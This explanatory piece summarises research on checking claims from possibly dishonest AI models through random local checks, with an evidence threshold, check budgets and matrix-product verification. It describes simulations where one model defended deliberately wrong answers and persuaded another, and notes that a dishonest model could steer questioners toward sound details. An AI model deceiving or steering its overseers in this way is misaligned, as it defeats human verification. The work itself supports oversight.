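The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20. This holds whatever strategy the model uses, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. A persuasive explanation adds no evidence unless a check passes.

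The number of checks needed can be impractically large. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it, so q is 99%. With c at 90%, each pass adds so little evidence that the organiser needs 332 passes, but Zhang and colleagues give the organiser a budget of 20. Going through the whole list would take 100 checks, and going through it twice would leave a 1% chance of missing the failure, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

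Longer reviews are also more likely to reject true claims, because each round is another chance for the model or the person to make a mistake that can cause a check to fail. The guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim is the chance that the model answers adequately times the chance that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all rounds. With c at 90%, that product is practically zero after 332 rounds.

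The approach works better when any error affects a large share of the possible checks. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply B by the list, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times the list. A wrong product has at most a 50% chance of passing. In Zhang and colleagues' example, which uses assumed rates of human error, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and give a correct one at least a 91% chance of acceptance. Multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, because people make mistakes in long calculations.

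Follow-up questions about whatever looks suspicious do not count as evidence by themselves, because a dishonest model could steer the questioner towards sound details. The organiser can mix these questions with random checks, but if only half the rounds are random, the schedule needs about twice as many rounds.

Much of what agents write doesn't meet these conditions. The claim and the records must stay fixed during the questioning, and any false claim must have a known minimum chance of failing a check. A schedule or a set of accounts can meet the second condition, but a research conclusion usually can't, because nobody can list its requirements so completely that every wrong conclusion would break at least one.

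Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. In their simulations, a second language model played the questioner and decided when it was convinced. The simulations left out the random checks and the evidence rule, so they do not test the guarantee. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told it was facing a smaller model. On a harder exam where Sonnet tried to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones.

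The most important missing number is c, the lowest chance that a person carries out a check correctly. An experimental average would not be enough, because the guarantee has to hold even if a model presents accurate details in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues suggest an experiment in which three groups get the same total time to review a claim. One group reviews it all at once, the second does local checks with the evidence already supplied, and the third does local checks with evidence on request. Comparing the last two groups would show whether questioning the model adds anything to having the evidence at hand.
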